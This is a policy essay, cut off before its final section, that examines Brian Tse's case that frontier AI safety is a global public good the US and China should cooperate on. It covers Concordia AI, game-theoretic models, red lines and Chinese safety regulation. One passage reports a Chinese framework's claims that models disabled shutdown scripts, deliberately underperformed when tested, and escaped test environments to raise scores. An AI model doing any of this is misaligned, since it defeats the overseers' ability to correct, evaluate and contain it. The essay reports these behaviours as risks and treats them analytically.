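# Brian Tse's argument that frontier AI safety is a global public good for the US and China

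## Brian Tse, Concordia AI and the meaning of "global public good"

Brian Tse, founder and chief executive of the Beijing-based social enterprise Concordia AI, argues that the worst risks of advanced AI threaten the United States and China alike, so the two countries should cooperate on safety even while they compete. He also argues that Americans who say China does not care about AI safety are wrong.

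AI safety here roughly means preventing large-scale harm from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The harm might come from an accident, from misuse (such as using a model to help build a biological weapon) or from loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

Tse's remark about China answers an argument that he considers common in American policy and tech circles. His *Time* op-ed, *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously*, opens by quoting it: "China doesn't care about AI safety—so why should we?" The host of *Chinese AI*, The Cognitive Revolution's autumn 2025 podcast interview with Tse, had encountered the same premise at a conference in Berkeley, where the people he spoke to included technical staff at frontier AI companies.

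The argument requires that both countries face the risk, that China is acting on it, and that cooperation can achieve something. Someone could accept that a runaway AI system would hurt everyone and still doubt that Beijing is doing much about it, or that talks between rivals would help.

### Tse and his organisation

Tse worked as an investment banker at J.P. Morgan before he turned to AI safety, according to SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025), a conference biography from Singapore. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he started in AI at Tsinghua University in Beijing about ten years before the interview, around the time of DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo. He then went to Britain as a policy affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group that began at Oxford, and studied how governments had handled earlier dual-use (civilian and military) technologies. He also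 served as a senior advisor to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and civil society groups together. Around 2019 he advised OpenAI on the social effects of its early language models, including GPT-2, and on how to release them. GovAI's *Brian Tse*, a staff biography, credits him with the Chinese version of the OpenAI Charter, the company's statement of principles. Back in Beijing he helped the Beijing Academy of AI write one of the first sets of AI ethics principles from Chinese institutions, and founded Concordia at about that time.

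This career makes Tse unusually well placed to explain each side to the other. But his worries are weak evidence of what Chinese officials think, because he formed them partly in Oxford, London and San Francisco.

Tse divides Concordia's work into three parts. Its staff advise government bodies and sit on national committees that write AI safety standards. They also help Chinese labs draw up safety procedures; the best-known result is a framework for managing severe risks from frontier models, written with Shanghai AI Lab. Finally, they organise meetings and publish research for foreign readers. Concordia reported at the time that its forum at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024 drew the Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, former Baidu president Zhang Ya-Qin and three members of the UN's advisory body on AI. Its publications include the yearly *State of AI Safety in China* reports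 and the newsletter *AI Safety in China*. In July 2026 Concordia also launched the second version of a platform on which it tests frontier models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards.

Western institutions treat Concordia as a serious counterpart. Tse attended the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, and Concordia was one of ten academic and civil society organisations at the follow-up summit in Seoul in 2024. Concordia has since joined the Partnership on AI, whose *Annual Report 2025* includes a statement from Tse on Concordia's joining.

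Zhou, Ng and Tse (2024) give the fullest public account of Concordia's independence on a conflicts-of-interest page in *The State of AI Safety in China*. They write that Concordia has no affiliation with any government or political group and takes no money from one. They disclose consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore, and add that none of this work was related to the report. They do not name the companies, give amounts or list any other funders. This matters somewhat because Concordia works with leading Chinese labs and also reports publicly on how careful they are, and readers cannot check whether any of those labs are among the companies that pay it.

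The ties to the Chinese state are working ties, and there are a good many of them:

- Concordia holds the post of deputy chief expert on the safety committee of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a trade body. Four central government departments oversee the alliance, as Zhou, Ng and Tse themselves point out.
- Its partner on the risk framework, Shanghai AI Lab, is a state-backed institution, as AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes.
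- The World AI Conference, where Concordia holds its yearly forum, has strong political backing. Premier Li Qiang gave the opening remarks in 2025, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the event, and President Xi Jinping attended in 2026.

Tse is open about this. When the podcast host compared Concordia to FAR AI, an American safety research group, Tse agreed that their missions were similar but said Concordia's role in national policy and standard-setting might set it apart. He also described the tech and policy worlds in Chinese cities as "quite intertwined".

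Critics object to that intertwining. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) supports dialogue on catastrophic risks but warns that the Communist Party's aim of using AI to build national strength puts "serious constraints on individual Chinese enterprises and scientists". The warning is about Chinese organisations generally, and there is no obvious reason Concordia would be exempt.

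However, Concordia's published work contains a fair amount of criticism that a mouthpiece would leave out. In 2024 Zhou, Ng and Tse wrote that the Chinese labs which had recently described their safety measures seemed to have done little about frontier risks. They singled out DeepSeek for a technical paper that reported no tests against any safety benchmark. Concordia AI also called the implementation of China's 2025 action plan on AI governance "unclear" and its proposal for a global AI organisation "vague". These are mild words, but an organisation that advises officials has obvious reasons to keep them mild. Outsiders can check what a Chinese document contains or how many papers a lab has published, so it seems reasonable to trust Concordia on such facts and to be more careful with its reading of what the leadership intends.

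### What makes something a public good

The "global public good" in this argument is a term from economics. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, set out the two tests that define it. A good is non-rivalrous if one party's use of it leaves no less for anyone else. It is non-excludable if nobody can shut others out of the benefit. A public good passes both tests, and a global public good passes them across the whole world. Combining the tests gives four kinds of good:

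| | Excludable | Non-excludable |
|---|---|---|
| **Rivalrous** | Private good: an oil reserve | Common good: fish in the ocean |
| **Non-rivalrous** | Club good: a satellite network | Public good: a stable climate |

A low risk of AI catastrophe belongs in the bottom right corner, next to a stable climate and a low risk of world war. If the risk falls for Americans because no AI system anywhere is likely to escape human control, it falls for Chinese people too, and nobody could exclude them from that benefit.

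AI safety is a global public good as an outcome, but the work that produces it is only partly one. Computing power and skilled researchers are rivalrous and excludable. A testing method is a club good at best, because a company can keep it secret. Blomquist and colleagues also describe what they call the "safety-capability paradox", in which a government may refuse to share some safety research with a rival because it makes models more capable. They think that countries can share shutdown mechanisms, incident-response plans and many testing protocols without giving much away. Research on alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its makers intend) is harder to separate from research that makes models more capable.

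Public goods tend to be in short supply. Suppose a safety measure costs 10 and spares each of two countries an expected loss of 6. The measure is worth funding, since together they gain 12. But a country that pays for it alone spends 10 to save itself 6, and it would save the same 6 for nothing if the other country paid, so each waits for the other and the measure goes unfunded. Economists use the term free riding for enjoying a good without contributing to it. Companies face the same temptation, since a lab bears the full cost of its safety work and gets only a small share of the benefit.

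If the measure instead spared each country a loss of 15, either one would do better to pay the whole 10 than to go without. The economist Mancur Olson called actors in this position a "privileged group", and Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers might be one for AI safety. This weakens part of the case for cooperation, because the worse the catastrophe a government expects, the more reason it has to invest in safety whatever its rival does. Blomquist and colleagues reply that great powers acting separately can still fuel a race, and so end up with less safety than if they had cooperated.

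How much one country can achieve alone depends on how the countries' efforts combine. Suppose the United States puts in 9 units of effort and China puts in 3.

For some goods, the world gets the sum of the efforts, which here is 12. Blomquist and colleagues cite the rules against chlorofluorocarbons, the gases that damaged the ozone layer. Both the countries that made the gases and those that used them had to take part. Common standards for testing AI models might work this way, because developers can move to countries that stay out.

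With a weakest-link good, the lowest contribution sets the level everyone gets. Disease control is the usual example, because an outbreak that one country misses can spread to all the others. Unsafe AI development in one place could likewise endanger people everywhere.

If the good depends on the single best effort, the world gets 9. A breakthrough in formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that software behaves as it should, would be an example if whoever found it shared it.

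These cases imply different American policies towards China. If safety came down to one breakthrough, the United States could make it and publish it, and would need Beijing only to be willing to use it. If safety is a weakest-link good, a tenth unit of American effort adds nothing, and only raising China's 3 units helps. Blomquist and colleagues expect different parts of AI safety to fit different models, which seems right. Tse's argument gets most of its force from the weakest-link part.

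### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase "AI safety as a global public good" entered international discussion in 2024, and Blomquist and colleagues trace its path in an appendix. A Chinese working report with nearly that title came out at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024. Its authors, who came from government and academic institutions, treated safety as one part of good governance, alongside reliability and fairness. They wanted countries to share mainly the knowledge of how to govern AI. The appendix lists eight authors, and Tse is not among them.

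The narrower meaning, which is closer to Tse's, dates from September 2024, when leading Chinese and Western scientists met in Venice for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety and issued a statement on catastrophic risks. Because those risks are global, they wrote, it is "necessary to recognize AI safety as a global public good". They called for agreements on emergency preparedness, a framework in which developers give assurances of safety, and international funds for independent research on safety and verification. Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, took part. The meeting was held in the Berggruen Institute's Venice building, and Nathan Gardels, a co-founder of the institute, titled his article about the meeting *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*.

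That same month, others used similar words for different things. The Manhattan Declaration, which 21 researchers and policy experts signed at the UN General Assembly, promoted AI itself as a global public good. The UN's advisory body on AI applied the term to pooled scientific knowledge. People who want AI technology to reach every country and people who want to prevent AI catastrophes can therefore both endorse "AI as a global public good" even if they agree on very little.

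Tse is associated with the phrase mainly through the paper by Blomquist and colleagues, published on 11 March 2025. He is one of its sixteen authors. Kayla Blomquist and Elisabeth Siegel of the Oxford China Policy Lab contributed equally as lead authors. The others include Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia, Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Robert Trager of Oxford, as well as Jia Kai and Zhao Jing, who also co-wrote the Shanghai report.

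Tse may not agree with everything in the paper. A note under the list of authors says that, with so many of them, "authorship does not imply agreement with every point", and Carnegie adds that it takes no institutional position. The authors examine the framing, set out a research agenda and decline to advocate specific policies. They also discuss possible problems with the idea at length. Calling safety everyone's responsibility could take pressure off the few companies and states that build frontier models. Poorer countries may suspect that safety rules will slow their development, much as they feared that limits on emissions would. Companies may invest less in safety research if they expect to have to give the results away. The authors come close to endorsing the idea only in the closing paragraph, where they write that a good outcome requires treating AI safety as "a fundamental public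 good requiring coordinated global action".

Tse rarely uses the phrase himself. He came closest at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, two months before the Shanghai report. In the transcript that Concordia AI published, he calls for an international network to test frontier models for early signs of danger, and suggests that it include organisations "working on safety testing from a public good perspective". He may have meant little more than "in the public interest". But he wanted the network to cover every major centre of AI development, so that the world would know if models anywhere were nearing a red line, an agreed limit on what an AI system may do or be able to do. This is weakest-link reasoning, so "global public good" is a fair label for Tse's position, though it is more a summary than a quotation.

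## The argument that the two countries share the risk

Tse has never set this argument out as a list of premises, but he has made each part of it in public. Pieced together from his talks and articles, it goes roughly like this:

1. The worst harms from AI would cross borders. Tse names AI-aided biological attack and loss of control in his *Time* op-ed of 13 August 2025.
2. Neither country can protect itself alone. This is the thinking behind the testing network that he called for at the Seoul summit in May 2024.
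3. Each country therefore gains from the other's safety work. Tse relies on this most in his autumn 2025 interview, where he proposes that governments and companies share their test results.

Tse made the part of this argument about racing much earlier, in a talk on cooperation between China and the West. He mentions there that OpenAI had decided "earlier this year" to hold back GPT-2, which dates the talk to 2019.

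### Harms that cross borders

Tse's examples in 2019 were too modest to make a government rethink its relations with a rival. For accidents he used the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, when high-frequency trading algorithms helped wipe about $1 trillion off the US stock market and other countries' markets reacted at once. For misuse he used GPT-2, which people anywhere might have used for impersonation or fake news. By February 2024 he was writing with Zhou and Ng about cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that escape human control. In *To Prevent an AI Apocalypse, the World Needs to Work With China*, published in The Diplomat, they called these "a prototypical shared threat".

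The argument is easier to make for biological attacks, because an engineered virus would spread regardless of who released it or whose model had helped. A month before the op-ed, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, the first product it classed as having "high" capability for biological risk. Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT Agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025) reported that the product could help novices create biological threats. AI might also help attackers disperse a pathogen, which is otherwise a key bottleneck, according to Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*.

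The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, ran an exercise at the Munich Security Conference in which a fictional extremist group used AI tools to engineer a virus, causing a pandemic that killed 60 million people. NTI's *AIxBio = Big Promise + New Risks* calls the scenario a plausible near-term risk, but the death toll was chosen by the designers and is not a forecast. The choice of attacker fits Tse's argument because neither Washington nor Beijing has anything to gain from arming such a group.

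It is harder to show that the two countries share the risk of losing control of AI. If a model misbehaves inside one company's data centre, the damage may stay there. It becomes an international problem if the model can copy itself to other machines or attack foreign networks, and nobody knows how likely that is. Tse responded to this uncertainty at Seoul by invoking the precautionary principle (roughly, that uncertainty does not justify failing to guard against very serious harm). In the remarks Concordia AI published, he stresses the wide range of possible outcomes and gives no probability of his own.

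That seems reasonable, but precaution alone does not favour cooperation, because an American who thinks Chinese dominance in AI would be a catastrophe can use the same principle to argue for racing.

People well outside Concordia also think the two countries share some of these risks. Jake Sullivan (2026), who was President Biden's national security adviser, writes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that neither side can safely race ahead without engaging the other on the grave risks to security. Daniel Castro (2025) of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, takes a similar view in *China US can compete and cooperate on AI*. He adds that the two countries could run joint research and safety tests without having similar laws.

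### What one country can do alone

The claim that neither country can protect itself alone is strongest for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Tse told The Cognitive Revolution that Chinese companies release most of their leading models openly. A strict American law on American labs would not stop someone in the United States from downloading a Chinese model and retraining it to answer questions about viruses. China has the same problem with American open-weight models, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

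It is defensible to say that neither country can fully protect itself alone, but Tse and his co-authors overstated the point in The Diplomat when they wrote that "working together is the only way to ensure safe AI". A government can harden its networks, watch for outbreaks and stockpile vaccines on its own, and those measures limit the damage wherever an attack begins. It can also make its own labs more careful.

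Even the two countries together could not do so. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) pointed out in May that some of the most useful measures, such as better physical security at biological labs, have to be global. It argues that Washington and Beijing need to lay the foundation for everyone else.

The Americans Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed a way to get protection without an agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy*, their paper, suggests that great powers could deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by being ready to sabotage any project that came close to achieving it. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

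Tse told the interviewer that the strategy would make matters worse, for two reasons. First, no event as visible as a nuclear test or a missile launch marks the point at which an AI project becomes a bid for dominance. He mentioned the well-known graph showing that the length of the tasks AI can complete keeps doubling, and asked which level would count. Second, a country that adopted the strategy would be announcing that it was willing to attack some of its rival's most valuable infrastructure, which could easily start a war.

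### Red lines, tests and emergency plans

Tse's alternative consists of three proposals, which he made at Seoul and repeated with some changes in the interview.

Tse wants governments to agree on red lines. At Seoul he suggested starting from existing texts, including a list of five red lines that Bengio and other scientists had drawn up at a meeting in Beijing. Their list covered deception and autonomous replication, meaning a model's ability to copy itself without human help. By 2025 Tse's own version had become more ambitious. It would prohibit systems that could spread weapons of mass destruction, replicate themselves, or improve themselves until "either humanity as a whole or other countries" could no longer understand and control them. Because it mentions other countries, the rule would also prohibit one country from gaining a runaway lead, which gives Beijing its own reason to want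 it.

He also wants continuous testing for early signs that a model is approaching a red line. In the interview he went beyond the network he had called for at Seoul and asked for common procedures for countries and leading companies to share their most relevant results with one another.

Finally, he wants emergency protocols that take effect when a model crosses a threshold. At Seoul he said these could require more safety research, assurances and human oversight until developers had shown the model to be safe. In the interview he focused more on having a plan ready before a crisis, so that governments would not let the crisis escalate.

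Each proposal depends on the others, and the framework that Concordia wrote with Shanghai AI Lab shows how they might connect. It adds "yellow lines", which are early warnings that trigger stronger safeguards before a model reaches a red line. In a hypothetical example, the red line is the ability to copy itself to outside servers unaided, and the yellow line is the ability to complete half of the necessary steps. A lab in Hangzhou tests its new model and finds that it has crossed the yellow line. The lab reports the result to the other labs and governments in the scheme, and under the protocol it must add safeguards before it trains the model further. Nobody would know about the problem without the test, and the lab could ignore the result if there were no protocol.

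Tse's objection to the sabotage strategy also applies to his own proposal. If nobody can say when an "intelligence explosion" has begun, it is a poor red line in both, and he gives no numerical thresholds in either version. The vagueness does less harm in his scheme, because a false alarm would delay a lab by some months, whereas under the sabotage strategy it could lead to the loss of a data centre. But somebody would still have to agree on the thresholds.

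His proposals also differ in how much they would require of governments. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* contrasts two aims for official talks. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would constrain China's development of AI and modestly limit American capabilities. The industry analyst Paul Triolo has in mind a mechanism for managing crises. Tse's red lines, which would prohibit some systems, are closer to McGuire's idea and would be much harder to negotiate than his emergency protocols, which are closer to Triolo's. Governments have moved first on something like the protocols. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the two countries have proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security.

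### The comparison with aviation

Tse's favourite model for future cooperation is civil aviation. He told The Cognitive Revolution that people who fly from Europe to the US, or from Singapore to China, rely on the same international safety standards, and he recalled that accidents had fallen roughly a hundredfold in a few decades. He would like a global framework to manage the risks of frontier AI in the same way. He thinks this effort has a good start because the framework he helped write closely resembles those of leading American labs and the EU's code of practice.

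The comparison works well in one respect. Rival countries accept common aviation rules without trusting each other much, because each wants its own passengers to be safe.

The comparison with aviation is weaker in other respects. A country can refuse to let an unsafe airline land, but it can't turn back a downloaded model in the same way. Aviation also became safe partly because investigators studied many crashes, and people may not get the chance to learn from an AI catastrophe like that. The history also suggests a slower route to international rules. Blomquist and colleagues note that international aviation standards grew out of local and national concerns about particular carriers, and that the Three Mile Island nuclear accident led to reforms in the US before it contributed to international rules.

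They use this history to answer the worry that making safety everyone's duty would relieve the leading developers of responsibility. They recommend starting with national and regional rules, assigning clear responsibility at each level, and matching the remedy to the problem. They say an international agreement on a safety measure could waste time and resources if one company can carry out the measure by itself.

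This is a fair answer, and Tse's proposals are mostly consistent with it. Aviation rules are international, but the manufacturer and the airline still have to answer for a crash. His emergency protocols would likewise apply to whichever lab's model had crossed the threshold. Responsibility seems more likely to be diluted in summit declarations, where governments can agree to share it without saying who has to do what.

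### Sharing safety work with a rival

If a lab in either country trains its model to refuse questions about making pathogens, people in both countries benefit, even if the labs share nothing. The "safety-capability paradox" arises only when one side hands over research. Blomquist and colleagues give the example of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Better interpretability would help people oversee AI systems, but it might also help them build more powerful and riskier ones.

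Tse tends to present the link between safety and capability as good news. His op-ed quotes China's Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang, who told the World Economic Forum in Davos that a driver needs working brakes to accelerate with confidence. Tse concludes that "true speed requires control". This gives a country a good reason to invest in its own safety, but it complicates the case for sharing safety methods. If better methods would help China develop AI faster, an American who cares mainly about staying ahead will want to keep them secret.

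Blomquist and colleagues propose that countries first identify the safety work that does not improve capabilities. For findings that might compromise security, they suggest trusted intermediaries, or rules under which a country discloses the main safety principles and withholds sensitive technical details. They do not settle which safety work leaves capabilities unimproved. In their recommendations, they list interpretability tools among the things that countries can credibly separate from capabilities, but earlier they use interpretability as an example of how safety and capabilities overlap.

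Nuclear security offers some precedent. In 2019 Tse pointed to a centre in Beijing that had direct funding from both governments and exchanged technical information on reducing the risk of accidents. However, unlike a better lock on a nuclear store, AI safety research can make the technology itself more powerful.

Tse's three proposals call mainly for agreed limits, test results and emergency plans, so they avoid the worst of this problem, though not all of it. A detailed result showing that a model can help with a dangerous task also reveals the model's capabilities to a rival. The two sides might have to settle for reporting that a model had exceeded an agreed limit, without explaining how.

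### When China's behaviour matters

When asked about politics after his 2019 talk, Tse said that game theory gave some grounds for hope. If several parties face large shared gains and shared losses, he said, they are more likely to be willing to cooperate instead of just competing. Whether they cooperate depends on how the gains arise. The example below illustrates this but is not Tse's.

Suppose safety work costs each country 3. The table shows what one country ends up with, after costs, under three assumptions about the benefits.

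| | Both countries act | It acts alone | Only the other acts | Neither acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **(a)** Each contribution gives both countries 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| **(b)** Each contribution gives both countries 4 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| **(c)** Both countries get 4, but only if both act | 1 | −3 | 0 | 0 |

In case (a), a country does better by 1 if it free rides, whatever the other does, so both end up with nothing instead of 1 each. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and only a change in the payoffs, such as an agreement that punishes cheating, would solve it. Believing in the other side's good intentions does not.

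In case (b), each country is in the position of Olson's "privileged group" and is better off by 1 if it acts, whatever the other does. In that case, the US should invest in safety without waiting for an agreement.

In case (c), a country should act only if it expects the other to. If the US thinks China will act with probability *p*, its expected gain from acting is 4*p* − 3, which is positive only when *p* is above 75%. If one American official puts *p* at 70% and another puts it at 80%, they should reach opposite conclusions about whether the US should act, even if they agree about everything else.

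The slogan about China that Tse attacks could be a good argument only in case (c), where the American decision depends on what China is likely to do, so Tse needs to show that it is false there. In case (b), the slogan doesn't matter because American safety work is worth doing for the US whatever China does. In case (a), the US has a reason not to do safety work even if China cares a great deal.

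The required level of trust also falls as the stakes rise. In case (c), it equals the cost divided by the benefit. If joint action were worth 30 to each country instead of 4, the US should act whenever it thought the chance of China doing its part was above 10%. So for someone who believes AI could cause a catastrophe, Chinese indifference is a reason to do nothing only if they are nearly certain of it.

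The case closest to reality probably depends on the risk. American companies build the most capable models, so American work on keeping those models under control protects Americans directly, much as in case (b). Misuse of open-weight models looks more like case (c), since a careful American lab achieves little if a Chinese model of similar ability will answer the questions that the lab's own model refuses. Tse's conclusion that the US must take safety seriously therefore depends less on China's record than his op-ed suggests. *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026) similarly concludes that the US has a national security interest in AI safety even if it neither trusts China nor slows its own development.

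A believer in the race has a good reply: safety has a higher cost for a country whose rival is neglecting it, because that country also falls behind. Suppose that in case (b) the cost rises from 3 to 5 when the other side does nothing. Acting alone then yields −1, while acting together still yields 5, compared with 4 for free riding. Each country would again act only if it thought the other would, although a probability of just over 50% is now enough.

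In 2019, Tse illustrated this pressure with the fatal 2018 crash of an Uber self-driving car. By his account, engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared its sensitivity would make them look bad next to their competitors.

Contact between the two countries could do the most good here. The Carnegie Endowment argued in July 2026 that each country will make the most important decisions internally, out of self-interest, but that engagement can show each side which safety practices the other uses or neglects. That could reduce some of the pressure to race. Engagement would also sometimes reveal neglect, and an American who learned that Chinese labs were skipping their tests would be right to lower *p*.

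Both sides have to form such a belief. Tse said in 2019 that constructive coordination depends on "common knowledge" of the shared risk, meaning that each side knows about the risk and knows that the other does too. His op-ed addresses American beliefs about China. In the interview, he described how, from China, the US can easily look like the country that has already decided to race, because American AI leaders talk about reaching human-level AI by 2027 while their government restricts chip exports.

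## The evidence that China takes AI safety seriously

Chinese researchers publish a growing number of papers on frontier AI safety, and official documents now discuss loss of control in some detail. The evidence is much weaker for the companies that build the models, since they publish little about how dangerous their models are. This matters to an American judging whether China will do its part, because the companies decide which models to release and with what safeguards. Concordia has supplied much of both the favorable and the unfavorable evidence.

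### Counting safety papers

In the 2026 edition of *State of AI Safety in China*, published in July, Concordia counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety for April 2026, up from around 36 for June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Concordia also identified 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities, and found that Shanghai AI Lab had co-authored about one paper in ten.

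Concordia started the series in October 2023, in time for Tse to share the first edition with other guests at Bletchley Park. The earlier figures in this table come from the spring 2024 edition.

| Period | Papers a month | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Seven months to autumn 2023 | 6 | Average |
| Six months to spring 2024 | Nearly 15 | Average |
| June 2025 | Around 36 | Single month |
| April 2026 | 57 | Single month |

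The count has risen nearly fourfold in two years, although single months are noisier than averages. The trend fits the statement in Tse's August 2025 op-ed that the number of such papers had more than doubled in a year.

For the spring 2024 edition of *The State of AI Safety in China*, Concordia collected papers and preprints with a substantial contribution from Chinese authors. It kept only work on large models or on AI models for science, which left out many safety papers about smaller systems. To find the key groups, it looked at the last two or three authors of each paper, who usually guide the research. A group qualified if one such person had at least three papers on the list. The threshold had been lower in 2023, so the number of groups fell from 13 to 11 in 2024 even though the number of papers rose. If Concordia has kept the threshold at three papers, a rise in papers will by itself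 tend to produce more key groups, so the 28 groups are not really separate evidence of growth.

A count of papers doesn't measure their quality, which Concordia tried to assess in 2024 by looking at lead researchers' awards and citations. In 8 of the 11 groups, at least one leading researcher had a best-paper award or nomination from a top conference, or ranked in the top 2% of the field by citations. Concordia called these measures incomplete and lagging. They also cover past work unrelated to safety. The label "Chinese" is loose too, since the 2024 list included Microsoft's research lab in Asia and a ByteDance team whose relevant researchers worked in the United States.

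AI research as a whole has also been growing, so safety's share of it may have grown much less than the number of safety papers. And most of the groups are at universities, which do not decide how DeepSeek or Alibaba trains its models. Researchers outside established institutions have "basically no money", according to an essay by Nick Corvino that EconoTimes quotes. Still, the papers refute the crudest form of the slogan, since they show that many capable people in China care about AI safety.

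### The op-ed's other facts

Tse also cited several signs that safety had become a political priority for the Chinese state. They seem accurate, but they have less to do with catastrophic risk than a reader of the op-ed might assume.

The Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, held a study session on AI on 25 April 2025. Xi spoke there of "unprecedented" risks and, in the same sentence, unprecedented opportunities, but most of the official summary is about making China self-reliant in AI, including in chips and basic software. Xi asked for systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks early and respond to emergencies, without specifying which emergencies.

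Tse says the National Emergency Response Plan lists AI safety alongside pandemics and cyberattacks. This is his most useful fact because it suggests that officials think AI could cause harm on a national scale. But a list entry doesn't specify what to prepare for. A Chinese standards body has since written guidelines for responding to AI emergencies, as Concordia reported in issue 23 of its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. Concordia also noted in that issue that the AI clause in China's Cybersecurity Law adds no new legal requirements.

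The removal of more than 3,500 products was part of a campaign by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. Its targets included apps that "undress" people in photographs, tools that clone faces or voices without consent, and unregistered AI services. These are real harms, but the campaign did not address engineered pandemics or runaway AI.

Tse claimed that China had issued more national AI standards in the first half of 2025 than in the previous three years combined. His count covered all AI standards, not only those on safety. The safety standards from that period included rules for training data, for labelling that data and for marking AI-generated content. A surge in such standards shows that the state is regulating AI quickly, but not that it is guarding against catastrophe.

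### Testing before release

Tse's op-ed also says that regulators require safety assessments before companies deploy generative AI. This refers to a filing system that China introduced in 2023. A company must file with the CAC before it offers the public a chatbot that could influence public opinion.

The company first assesses itself against a standard from TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards. The 2024 version lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of other people's rights, and answers too unreliable for sensitive uses such as medicine. It also sets numerical pass marks:

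- Reviewers check a random sample of at least 4,000 pieces of training data, and at least 96% must be acceptable.
- The model answers at least 1,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
- The model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of those that it ought to answer.

The company then submits its results and gives the regulator access to the model, so that officials can run their own tests.

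None of the 31 risks concerns loss of control or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Under a separate passage in the 2024 standard, developers should watch for models that might deceive people, copy themselves, or help with biological or chemical weapons, but the passage sets no pass mark. The existing marks would be unsuitable anyway, because a 90% pass rate may be good enough for offensive or politically awkward answers, but even one useful answer about pathogens could be too many. The system also doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally, where a loss of control could begin.

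The filing system still supports Tse's argument a little. China already has a regulator that can keep a chatbot off the market until it passes a test, and adding questions about pathogens to that test would be a fairly small change.

### Censorship and loss of control

The strongest objection to Tse's evidence is that much of what China calls AI safety is political control of content. The Chinese term, *rengong zhineng anquan*, covers both safety and security, so readers can easily mistake a document about one for a document about the other. China Media Project argues that key aspects of the state's approach are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". Its example of an "imagined convergence" with the West is an AI safety pledge that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and other Chinese companies signed in December 2024.

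The objection is largely right about the filing system, where socialist values come first on the list. Tse replies that the emergency plan and TC260's safety framework cover more than content. The emergency plan is too vague to be strong evidence, but the framework is good evidence and has improved with each version.

In the first version, in September 2024, TC260 wrote that nobody could rule out a future AI that acquired resources, copied itself and competed with humans for control. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the second version, a year later, added a scenario in which AI makes a sudden "leap" in intelligence before doing so, and a new principle of preventing loss of control. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, saw growing concern in the second version about loss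 of control and the abuse of open-source models.

The third version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), came out on 14 September 2026 and describes some of this behaviour as already happening. It reports that some models have altered or disabled shutdown scripts to carry on with a task. Others have noticed that they were being tested and deliberately done worse, and some have broken out of their test environments into real outside systems to improve their scores. In the preface, TC260 warns that AI has begun to improve itself, and that people may no longer be able to foresee or control where this leads. TC260 also calls for research into shared norms for catastrophic risks. It repeats Xi's request for monitoring, early warning and emergency response almost word for word, and ties it to keeping AI under human control.

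None of this would be useful for censorship. The government was also closely involved in the framework. The CAC guided the work, and its data and technology centre helped draft the text, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

However, companies don't have to follow the framework. Wen Yuheng, a Chinese scholar of AI law, describes it in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) as a non-mandatory benchmark that regulators may use. TC260 also calls innovation the "first priority" and lists other countries' export controls among the safety risks. So the document deals with industrial policy and China's dispute with the US as well as catastrophic risk.

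Chinese officials have begun to turn the general principles into more specific guidance for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. In May 2026 the CAC and other bodies issued guidelines that require developers to improve how they detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. The guidelines name "operational loss of control" as a risk and state that users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. TC260 has also published a 90-page report on agents. According to Concordia's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, the report deals mainly with near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, but includes some measures for limiting an agent's autonomy.

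It is harder to tell how worried officials are. Xi told the World AI Conference in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control", and Concordia reported in September that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the risks of combining AI with biology. But a major state-affiliated think tank had earlier ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term, according to Concordia's *AI Safety in China #24*.

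Many people in China seem to trust the state to deal with a rogue AI. In The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), Lily Kuo suggests that Beijing could simply pull the plug, black out the internet and round up those responsible. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that when American AI leaders called for a slowdown in September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering". A government can want human control of AI and still reject a slowdown, especially one proposed by its rival's companies. But Tse's argument depends on China doing more than acknowledging the danger. If officials think they can always switch a dangerous system off, they will probably not make large sacrifices to prevent one from being built.

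### What the companies do

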